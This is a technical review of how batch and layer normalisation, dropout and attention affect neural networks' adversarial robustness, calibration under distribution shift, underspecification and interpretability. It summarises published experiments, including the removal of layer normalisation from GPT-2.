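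Recall is where language models without full attention have tended to fall behind. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, an efficient alternative. They attributed 82% of the difference in perplexity to tokens that a model can predict by recalling something from earlier in the text. These tokens are a small share of the total, so a model can predict them poorly and still have a good average loss.

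Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers to preserve recall. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi Team used three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The model did better overall than a full-attention model with the same training recipe, on both short and long texts, and needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values. Its linear layers also updated their state with a more selective rule than the simple sum above.

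MiniMax, another developer, used a hybrid in an earlier model but returned to full attention for MiniMax-M2 in 2025. The company said its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale they were weaker at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The two developers used different kinds of linear attention and different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

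Single-pass pretraining leaves little generalisation gap, so differences in pretraining loss between full and linear attention mainly reflect how well each can fit the text, including the parts that depend on exact recall.

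## Do the three components make networks less brittle?

A brittle network can classify new images from its usual source accurately and still fail when those images change slightly. Researchers test for brittleness with adversarial attacks, in which they search for a small change to the input that causes an error. They also test networks on natural corruption, such as fog, and distribution shift, such as a different camera, where nobody chooses the changes to exploit the network's weaknesses. They check too for confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the network assigns a high probability, so its users get no warning.

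The usual attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts near an image $x$ with label $y$ and repeats the step

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(x', y))\big)$$

Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, this changes the image to raise it. The operation $\Pi$ keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original.

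Small changes to an image can have a large effect when an attack chooses them so that their effects add up. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has size 0.05. An attack that moves each value by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 = 4.6$. If each value instead moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the score typically changes by only 0.08. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still be easy to attack.

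### Batch normalisation and attacks

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation and tested them on clean images, on images with random noise, and under PGD attack. In the table, the wide residual network listed as having no batch normalisation uses Fixup initialisation but still has one normalisation layer before the classifier.

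| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-8 | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | One layer | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Yes | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |

Batch normalisation improved accuracy on clean images in every pair and reduced it on noisy and attacked ones. Larger learning rates can't be the whole cause, because both versions of VGG-8 on CIFAR-10 trained at the same rate.

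Higher clean accuracy does not seem to fully explain the loss of robustness. In a longer CIFAR-10 experiment, a VGG-11 without batch normalisation and a VGG-8 with it had almost the same clean accuracy, 90.4% and 90.5%, but scored 53.7% and 40.6% under attack. However, depth also matters. A VGG-13 without batch normalisation scored only 40.3% under attack, less than a VGG-11 with it.

The results for natural corruption depend on its type. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, batch normalisation raised the average error by about 2 points. Most of the harm came from noise, and in VGG-13 accuracy under Gaussian noise fell by 21 points. But in the wide residual network, it improved accuracy by 4.9 points on images with altered contrast and by 2.8 on snowy ones. Dauphin and Cubuk, who averaged over 15 corruptions, found no difference.

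Galloway and colleagues compared four ready-made VGG networks on ImageNet, each with and without batch normalisation. Under attack, batch normalisation lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) by 8.5 to 11 points in all four. Under noise, three of the four did better with batch normalisation. The evidence that batch normalisation makes networks easier to attack is therefore much more consistent than the evidence on noise.

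Weight decay can offset much of the vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with batch normalisation on one hidden layer or none:

| Weight decay | Batch normalisation | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| No | Yes | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| Yes | No | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |

The normalised network with weight decay withstood attacks better than the plain network without it, but lost 2 points of clean accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy had reduced weight decay when they introduced batch normalisation. A developer who checks only clean accuracy could do the same without noticing the loss of robustness.

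### Possible causes of the vulnerability

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attributed the extra vulnerability of batch-normalised networks to the means and variances stored during training. Attacked images shift the distribution of the activations, so these statistics no longer fit. When the researchers normalised with statistics from the attacked batch instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared.

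If stored statistics were the whole explanation, normalisation methods that don't store any should be safe. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) tested several such methods in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. Instance normalisation rescales each channel of each image separately, and group normalisation does the same for groups of channels. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a PGD attack that limits the total length of the change to each image.

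| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 VGG-16, clean | Attack | ImageNet ResNet-50, clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 34.0% | 71.6% | 28.0% |
| Batch | 93.7% | 28.6% | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Layer | 92.5% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 17.4% |
| Group | 92.8% | 26.7% | 74.7% | 20.3% |
| Instance | 90.7% | 13.4% | 68.0% | 13.7% |

Every kind of normalisation made these networks easier to attack. On ImageNet, layer normalisation also slightly lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. Batch normalisation's stored statistics may add to its vulnerability, but they can't explain the results for the other methods.

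Benz and colleagues proposed that normalised networks rely more on non-robust features. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A faint texture that often appears in photographs of one class can be useful without being robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse it with tiny changes.

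A network that relies on non-robust features is vulnerable almost by definition, so the explanation needs evidence beyond that vulnerability. Benz and colleagues measured how much the gradient with respect to the image changes direction after a small random change to the image. The direction changed more in normalised networks throughout ordinary training. Normalised networks were also worse on noisy images, but better on foggy and low-contrast ones. The researchers argue that noise mainly destroys non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mainly destroy robust ones. These results fit the explanation, but none shows why normalisation would favour non-robust features.

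Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that stacked batch normalisation layers can enlarge a tiny difference between two inputs exponentially with depth, even if the weight matrices never stretch a vector. This mechanism doesn't involve features or nonlinear activation functions.

A batch of two examples with two activations each is enough to see how. Write it as a 2 × 2 matrix with one column per activation, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the columns. Each layer mixes the columns by a rotation through an angle $\alpha$ and then, in the simplified normalisation that the proof uses, rescales each column to length 1. The new angle $\theta'$ satisfies

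$$\sin\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1 - \sin^2(2\alpha)\cos^2\theta}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 26.6 degrees, then $\sin 2\alpha = 0.8$ and a small $\theta$ grows by a factor of 5/3 in each layer. After 20 layers, an angle of 0.001 degrees has become about 25 degrees. Columns that are exactly parallel stay parallel, so two almost identical batches, one with parallel columns and one without, end up far apart. Soleymani and colleagues also proved that a classifier built on such a network can have a clear margin on an input and still misclassify it after an exponentially small change.

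This is a worst case. When the researchers compared random pairs of nearby inputs, the differences hardly grew with depth. The proof also uses the statistics of the current batch. At inference, stored statistics turn each normalisation layer into a fixed linear map, so the mechanism no longer applies in the same form.

The theory predicts that changes which add new directions to a low-rank input do more harm than changes within its existing directions. In a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, independent pixel noise did reduce accuracy much more than equally strong noise that altered only an image's singular values (the strengths of its existing patterns). But the theorem is about the rank of a batch, not the rank of a single image as in this experiment. The tests also used only networks with batch normalisation, so they don't show that normalisation caused the difference.

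Other recent work keeps batch normalisation but tries to limit how much it can stretch its input. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting the stretch of a convolutional layer makes the following batch normalisation layer stretch more. This follows from scale invariance, because the normalisation layer then divides by a smaller standard deviation. Limiting the two layers together avoids the problem, and the paper reports that this improves robustness without lowering accuracy.

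*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) replaces the batch mean and variance with shrinkage estimates, which have a smaller average squared error and give the layer a smaller local Lipschitz constant. It reports better results on image classification, brain scans and street scenes, both with and without attacks. Its theory models attacks as random disturbances, but a real attacker chooses the most damaging change.

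### Adversarial training without batch normalisation

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images $x^*$ as well as clean ones:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell(x, y) + \lambda\,\ell(x^*, y)$$

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) traced part of this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images produce different activation statistics, and a single layer has to normalise both. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation layers helped, as did group normalisation. However, choosing between separate layers at inference requires knowing whether an image has been attacked.

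In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoided that choice by using the normaliser-free ResNets of Brock, De and colleagues. They trained on ImageNet with $\lambda = 0.5$ and allowed pixel values to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. AutoAttack, in the last column, combines several stronger attacks.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
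|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, batch normalisation | 76.1% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, batch normalisation | 59.3% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial training, normaliser-free | 74.1% | 22.5% | 9.4% |

Removing batch normalisation recovered nearly all the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and also improved robustness. According to the paper's abstract, the normaliser-free network was 23.6% accurate under PGD. But under the strongest attack, the best network misclassified more than nine tenths of the images.

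Mixed statistics probably explain only part of the gain. Instance normalisation doesn't mix statistics across images, so it should also solve that problem. But in a smaller network, ResNet-26, it raised clean accuracy only from 52.7% to 56.8%, while the normaliser-free version reached 70.1%. Normaliser-free networks also differ in other ways, such as standardising their weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing one layer.

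Batch normalisation layers usually hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters (Vlaar, 2025, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*), but adversarially training them alone can make a network more robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) did this with ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and obtained moderate robustness. The same training gave no meaningful robustness in a network with random weights. An ordinary network therefore seems to contain features that can support a more robust classifier if batch normalisation scales and shifts them differently.

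### Stored statistics under distribution shift

Natural shifts cause a different problem for batch normalisation, one that is often easy to repair. Suppose an activation had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, but has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on foggy ones. With the stored training statistics, a typical foggy image gets a normalised value of −3, so later layers receive inputs far outside the range they usually saw in training. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on foggy images brings the typical value back to 0, and needs no labels or further training.

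Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combined the stored mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ new images:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and did the same for the variance. The number $N$ says how many new images the stored statistics are worth. With $N = 16$ and eight foggy images, the mean in the example becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 = 8$.

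They tested this on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet's validation images with 15 main kinds of corruption at five strengths. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images per batch and to 50.7% with all the images of each corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar rise for the same architecture, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and reported that about 32 images are enough. The network's weights stayed the same, so a large part of the original drop in accuracy came from wrong statistics rather than missing features.

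The repair works when many inputs share the same shift. All figures in the next table are errors, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error, relative to AlexNet's error. In the "mixed" column, the images in each batch have different corruptions. ObjectNet is a separate collection of object photographs.

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C | Mixed corruptions | ObjectNet |
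|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 76.7 | 61.1% | 78.2% |
| Batch normalisation, new statistics | 62.2 | 60.9% | 76.0% |
| Group normalisation | 72.4 | 57.3% | 70.8% |
| Fixup, no normalisation | 72.0 | 56.8% | 71.5% |

Schneider and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation itself isn't the reason networks fail on corrupted images, because a batch-normalised network with new statistics beat two other designs on ImageNet-C. Those statistics came from a set of images with the same corruption, which gave the network extra information. Without that information, its stored statistics made it the most brittle of the three. New statistics helped little on mixed corruptions or ObjectNet, where the other two designs stayed ahead.

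New statistics also don't help when the network relies on the wrong features. On ImageNet-A, which contains unmodified photographs that researchers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error stayed above 99%. Very large training sets can make adaptation unnecessary. Networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained nothing from adaptation, and the largest network became slightly worse.

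Nado, Padhy and colleagues studied the same method in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) and also measured confident errors. A network is well calibrated if, for example, its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a network is 90% confident on 100 images and gets 70 right, that group has an error of 0.20.

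Recomputing the statistics improved both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images, and a batch of 100 images gave most of the benefit. Nado and colleagues also computed the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for later batches, which reduced performance only slightly. The statistics therefore need to match the corruption, but they need not come from the images the network is classifying.

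Accuracy can also fall while calibration improves. On ImageNet-v2, a new test set that resembles the original, replacing the stored normalisation statistics with new estimates cut accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% but lowered calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065. Accuracy fell because the stored statistics still fit the data and the new estimates were noisier. The network also became less confident, which brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

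### Small batches and batches of one class

A small batch gives unreliable statistics. With a batch of one, an ordinary fully connected layer subtracts each activation from itself and outputs zero for every input. Convolutional layers avoid this because they also average over positions in the image, but they still lose the overall level of each channel. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images before new statistics alone beat the stored ones, but even a single image helped when they mixed in the stored statistics.

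A large batch can also fail if all its images belong to one class. Suppose a unit outputs 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else, and a tenth of the training images show dogs. The stored mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so a dog gets a normalised value of +3. In a batch that contains only dogs, the mean is 6 and every dog gets 0. The layer has removed the evidence that the images show dogs, just as it would remove an effect of the weather or the camera.

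Such batches are common in practice, for instance when a camera films one object for several seconds. In 2023, Niu and colleagues studied test-time adaptation with mixed shifts, small batches and unbalanced classes, and found that batch normalisation was a major cause of failure in all three settings. Networks with layer or group normalisation were more stable because these methods don't compute statistics across images.

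Those networks can still fail if adaptation also updates their weights. A common method trains the network during use to make its predictions more confident. Niu and colleagues found that the network can end up predicting the same class for every image, which makes its predictions confident but not accurate. Their remedy leaves out images that produce very large gradients and steers the weights towards flat minima.

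### Dropout as a measure of uncertainty

Researchers have used dropout mainly to detect possible errors. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at inference and passing each input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. If three passes give a class probabilities of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.71, the average is 0.70, and the wide spread suggests the prediction may be wrong. The method works with any network trained with dropout, but 50 passes take about 50 times as much computation as one.

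Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, which narrows as evidence accumulates. They showed that, under certain assumptions, training with dropout and weight decay fits an approximation to such a posterior.

The main objection, which Osband made in 2016, is that the spread of the predictions need not shrink with more data. In the earlier linear model, the variance of the random predictions equals the dropout penalty, which for given weights doesn't depend on the number of training examples. With a single input of 1, a weight of 2 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the predictions are 0 or 4, whether the weight comes from a hundred examples or a million. The variance of a true posterior in linear regression would be roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples.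 Osband argued that dropout with a fixed rate confuses randomness in the outcome with uncertainty about the model.

Defenders can reply that the dropout rate should depend on the data. In 2017, Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced a version of dropout that learns the rate during training, so it can fall as the dataset grows. This answers the objection about the amount of data, but Le Folgoc and colleagues argued in 2021 that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating its posterior. In test cases with exact solutions, the dropout distribution gave the true model zero probability.

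The spread can also be small where there is no training data. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on that layer, the variance is a weighted sum of squared activations. Each squared activation is a convex function of the input, so the variance halfway between two inputs can't exceed the average of the variances at those inputs. So if the training data form two separate clusters, the network can't be more uncertain in the gap between them than it is, on average, at the clusters. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved this limitation in 2020, but it doesn't automatically carry over to deeper networks.

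Dropout sampling may still give useful uncertainty estimates even if its theory is doubtful. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing it with other methods on increasingly shifted image, text and advertising data. Every method's calibration worsened as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data didn't guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best overall. The thinned networks that dropout samples share weights, so they tend to make similar mistakes.

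Nado and colleagues later combined averages of ten networks with recomputed batch statistics. The calibration of this combination hardly changed as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted. The two methods correct different problems, since averaging reduces the errors of individual networks and new statistics bring the activations back into their usual range.

Random dropping gives little protection against deliberate attacks. It makes each gradient noisy, which can defeat a simple attack, but an attacker can average the gradients over many random masks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this to a defence that randomly dropped activations at inference, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with small changes to the images.

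### Attention compared with convolution

Several early studies reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but the networks they compared often differed in size, training data and augmentation as well as in their use of attention. In 2021, Bai, Mei and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, the transformer DeiT-S and the convolutional ResNet-50, and matched their training more closely.

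Under adversarial training, the transformer's advantage did not depend on attention. With its usual ReLU activations, ResNet-50 classified about 26% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 35% for the transformer DeiT-S. ResNet-50 also reached about 35% when it used GELU instead, a smooth activation function that transformers normally use. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 67% for all three networks.

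Under distribution shift, however, DeiT-S remained more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult images, even when it had no extra training data and the two models were trained similarly. Bai, Mei and colleagues attributed this to the transformer's architecture, particularly self-attention.

But a transformer block has other features besides attention. In a 2022 study, Wang, Bai and colleagues transferred some of them to convolutional networks. They divided the input image into patches, let each convolution cover a larger area, and used fewer activation and normalisation layers. The resulting networks had no attention but matched or exceeded comparable transformers on robustness tests. Attention may still be one way to achieve this robustness, but it isn't required.

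### Occasional errors on long, simple sequences

In language models, attention can also fail on tasks that require almost no reasoning. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied this in 2023 with flip-flop language modelling, a task that tests whether a model can remember a single bit. A sequence contains the instructions "write", "ignore" and "read", each followed by a bit. After "read", the model must give the bit that followed the most recent "write". In the sequence "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

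A small LSTM learned this rule and applied it without errors, even when the test sequences had a different mix of instructions. Transformers were nearly always correct but kept making occasional errors, most often when the latest "write" was unusually far back. Liu, Ash and colleagues call these errors attention glitches and suggest that they may contribute to some factual and reasoning errors in large language models.

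The LSTM can keep the bit in its hidden state and change it only when a new "write" appears. An attention head has to find the latest "write" again at every "read", and every other token takes some of the attention. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and all others have 0, it gets 98% of the attention among 512 tokens but only 18% among 100,000. A head that gives more weight to recent tokens can make a different error by attending to a recent "ignore" instead of an older "write".

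The errors are easy to miss because they are rare on sequences like those in training. Larger models and standard regularisers, including dropout and weight decay, sometimes reduced the errors but didn't reliably remove them. Adding more of the rare sequences with long gaps to the training data worked best. That works when developers know which cases are rare, as in this artificial task. With ordinary text, they would first have to find out which long-range dependencies the training data lack.

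## What the components reveal about the learned function

The transformers in the flip-flop experiment were nearly always right on ordinary test sequences, but they hadn't learned the rule exactly. A test score is an average over a sample of inputs from one source, so two networks can get the same score but compute different functions. If normalisation, dropout or attention raises the score, the network has become more accurate on inputs from that source, but this doesn't show which rule it follows or how it behaves on other inputs.

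### Equal scores, different functions

Suppose every 7 in a set of handwritten digits has a crossbar and no other digit does. One network recognises 7s by the crossbar and another by the overall shape. The two score equally well on new digits from the same source, but only the second recognises a 7 that has no crossbar.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that perform equally well on the test set. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a misleading cue that improves the test score, as when a skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified problem, the good cue and the misleading one give equal test scores, so an arbitrary choice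 such as the random seed can decide which one the network uses.

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger residual network pretrained on about 300 million images, varying only the seed and the initialisation used for fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

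| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted which networks would do well on corrupted ones. Even on the ordinary test set, two ResNet-50 networks with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the images.

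Ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. The difference was statistically significant, although only 287 images came from the new camera. The seed affected how strongly the language model BERT relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

All 50 ResNet-50 networks had the same layers, so the architecture didn't determine which function they learned. The study didn't vary normalisation or dropout, so it doesn't show whether either affects how much the functions differ. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that choices made to ease training, such as the initial weights or the learning rate schedule, can change a network's behaviour in use without changing its test score. Adding a normalisation layer is also such a choice. Galloway and colleagues' two VGG networks,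 which differed in both depth and batch normalisation, had almost equal accuracy on clean images but were 13 points apart under attack.

### Engineering before explanation

One reply is that useful engineering often comes before the theory that explains it. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained the limits on their efficiency. Similarly, batch normalisation sped up training even though the original explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. If a network performs well on the inputs it will receive in use, its developers may not need to know why.

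This reply depends on the quality of the tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests, which measure performance on particular groups, on deliberately altered data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. These tests can distinguish between networks that look the same on an ordinary test set, but only if someone has thought of the relevant difference. In the example of the 7s, a developer has to suspect that the crossbar matters before testing digits without it.

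Researchers understand some of the changes these components make. At inference, batch normalisation is a fixed linear map. Query-key normalisation without learned gains limits every attention logit, and dropout in a linear model adds a known penalty. Unlike test scores, the first two facts hold for every possible input. However, they only describe individual layers, so they don't show what function the whole network has learned. Even if researchers know that no logit can exceed 8, for instance, they still have to examine the trained network to learn which tokens a head attends to.

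### Single units under batch normalisation and dropout

In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for checking whether single units in an image network respond to concepts that people recognise. They ran each network on images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the outlines. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area of the marked regions and that concept's outlines.

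In versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, batch normalisation clearly reduced the number of interpretable units. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Training from different random seeds gave similar numbers of detectors, so the effect of batch normalisation was probably not due to chance.

A network can lose interpretable units and still compute the same function. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to grass, with activations $d$ and $g$. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives units with activations $(d+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-d)/\sqrt{2}$. Each now responds to a mixture of dogs and grass, but the next layer's weights can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's output stays the same. When Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of a trained network, they found far fewer concept detectors, even though the activations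 contained the same information. They suggested that batch normalisation makes such rotations easier during training, but didn't test this separately.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested how much networks depend on single units by switching off a growing number of randomly chosen units and measuring the fall in accuracy. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among networks trained on true labels, those that generalised better tolerated losing more units.

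Dropout made networks tolerate losing about as many units as it had removed in training, but gave little protection beyond that. Batch normalisation made networks more tolerant even though it never switches units off. Dauphin and Cubuk later found the same when they removed half the features of ResNet-50 networks.

Morcos and colleagues also measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

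Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity, spreading information about each class over more units. This fits with Bau and colleagues' result, although they measured a different property.

Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing other units. A unit that is easy to describe, such as one that responds mainly to cats, may therefore contribute little to the network's decisions. Batch normalisation reduces the number of interpretable units, which shows that units are a poor basis for explaining these networks, but not that the functions the networks learn are harder to explain in other terms.

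### Removing layer normalisation from trained models

Layer normalisation is harder to analyse than batch normalisation because it still computes statistics at inference. One way to find out what it contributes is to remove it from a trained model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each layer's standard deviation, which differs from token to token, with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

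$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta_i$$

Once the normalisation layer is linear, the neighbouring weights can absorb it. This removes more than replacing the layer with Dynamic Tanh, which is still nonlinear.

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) found that when he replaced all the LayerNorm layers in the smallest GPT-2 at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, much worse than random guessing. The model could recover if he replaced the layers gradually and fine-tuned it along the way.

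Baroni and colleagues developed this into a method that also works on the larger models:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly with all its normalisation layers in place.
2. Replace the layer before the first feed-forward network with its linear version, setting $\bar\sigma$ to the current average standard deviation.
3. Fine-tune for a few steps so that the loss can recover, then do the same in the next block.
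4. Repeat the process for the inputs to queries and keys, then for the inputs to values, and finally for the layer before the predictions.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, this takes 145 separate replacements. Baroni and colleagues also added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes different tokens' vectors towards the same standard deviation. An earlier version without the penalty worked only on the smallest model. Fine-tuning used about 160 million tokens for GPT-2 Small and 410 million for GPT-2 XL, so a model 12 times as large needed less than three times as much text.

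The table shows the loss on text from The Pile, a large mixed collection. Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the text they used for fine-tuning. The control models were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept their normalisation layers.

| Model | Original | Control | Without layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
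| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

For GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by 0.03 compared with the original model. About a third of that increase also appeared in the control, so it came from fine-tuning on different text. In GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the increase came from this fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap to the controls.

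These losses are small but not negligible. In the earlier study, Heimersheim estimated that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking a model from 117 to 93 million parameters. He didn't expect developers to remove layer normalisation from models they deploy.

### Extreme errors on unfamiliar text

On unfiltered text from The Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer normalisation had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was close to the original's, at 1.09 compared with 1.01. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average. In each, the errors began at a control character, tab or line break in a combination that didn't occur in the fine-tuning text. The loss on single tokens then reached up to 5 million.

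Ordinary layer normalisation keeps the token scores, and therefore the loss, within a limit set by the weights. The final normalisation layer scales every vector to the same length before applying the learned gain and bias. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 channels, this length is about 40. If the divisor is constant instead, a vector that grows a thousandfold produces scores about a thousand times larger.

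The filtered results show that the model can do without layer normalisation on text like its training data, but the three sequences show that normalisation also protected it on rare inputs. An average over familiar text would not have shown the problem on rare inputs.

### Measuring what each part of the model contributes

Removing layer normalisation also makes some explanations of the model exact. In a transformer, each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the vector on the skip connection. Without the final normalisation, the last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is the sum of the separate contributions. When the normalisation is present, direct logit attribution approximates these contributions by treating its divisor as a constant.

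The divisor depends on the whole vector, so it isn't really constant. Suppose one head adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), so the final vector is (3, 4). For simplicity, suppose also that the final layer divides by the vector's length, which is 5, and that a token's score is the first component of the result, 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives the second head a contribution of zero, because it adds nothing to the first component. But if we remove that head, the vector becomes (3, 0), its length is 3, and the score rises to 1. The second head had lowered the score by 0.4 by making the vector longer.

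Baroni and colleagues compared the attributed contribution of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the true change in the correct token's score when they removed the head's output from the final vector. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original model, 58% in the control, and zero in the model without layer normalisation. The zero is a mathematical result, since the two calculations are identical when the divisor is fixed. The size of the error in ordinary models is more useful to know, because researchers often use attributed contributions to approximate true effects in them.

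Another method, attribution patching, didn't improve. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second and measure how the output changes. If $f$ is the output and $a$ the activation, attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}})$$

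Using the gradient to estimate the effect of changing each activation avoids a separate run for every activation, but the estimate is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. If $f = a^2$ and $a$ changes from 1 to 3, the gradient at $a = 1$ gives an estimated change of 4, while the true change is 8.

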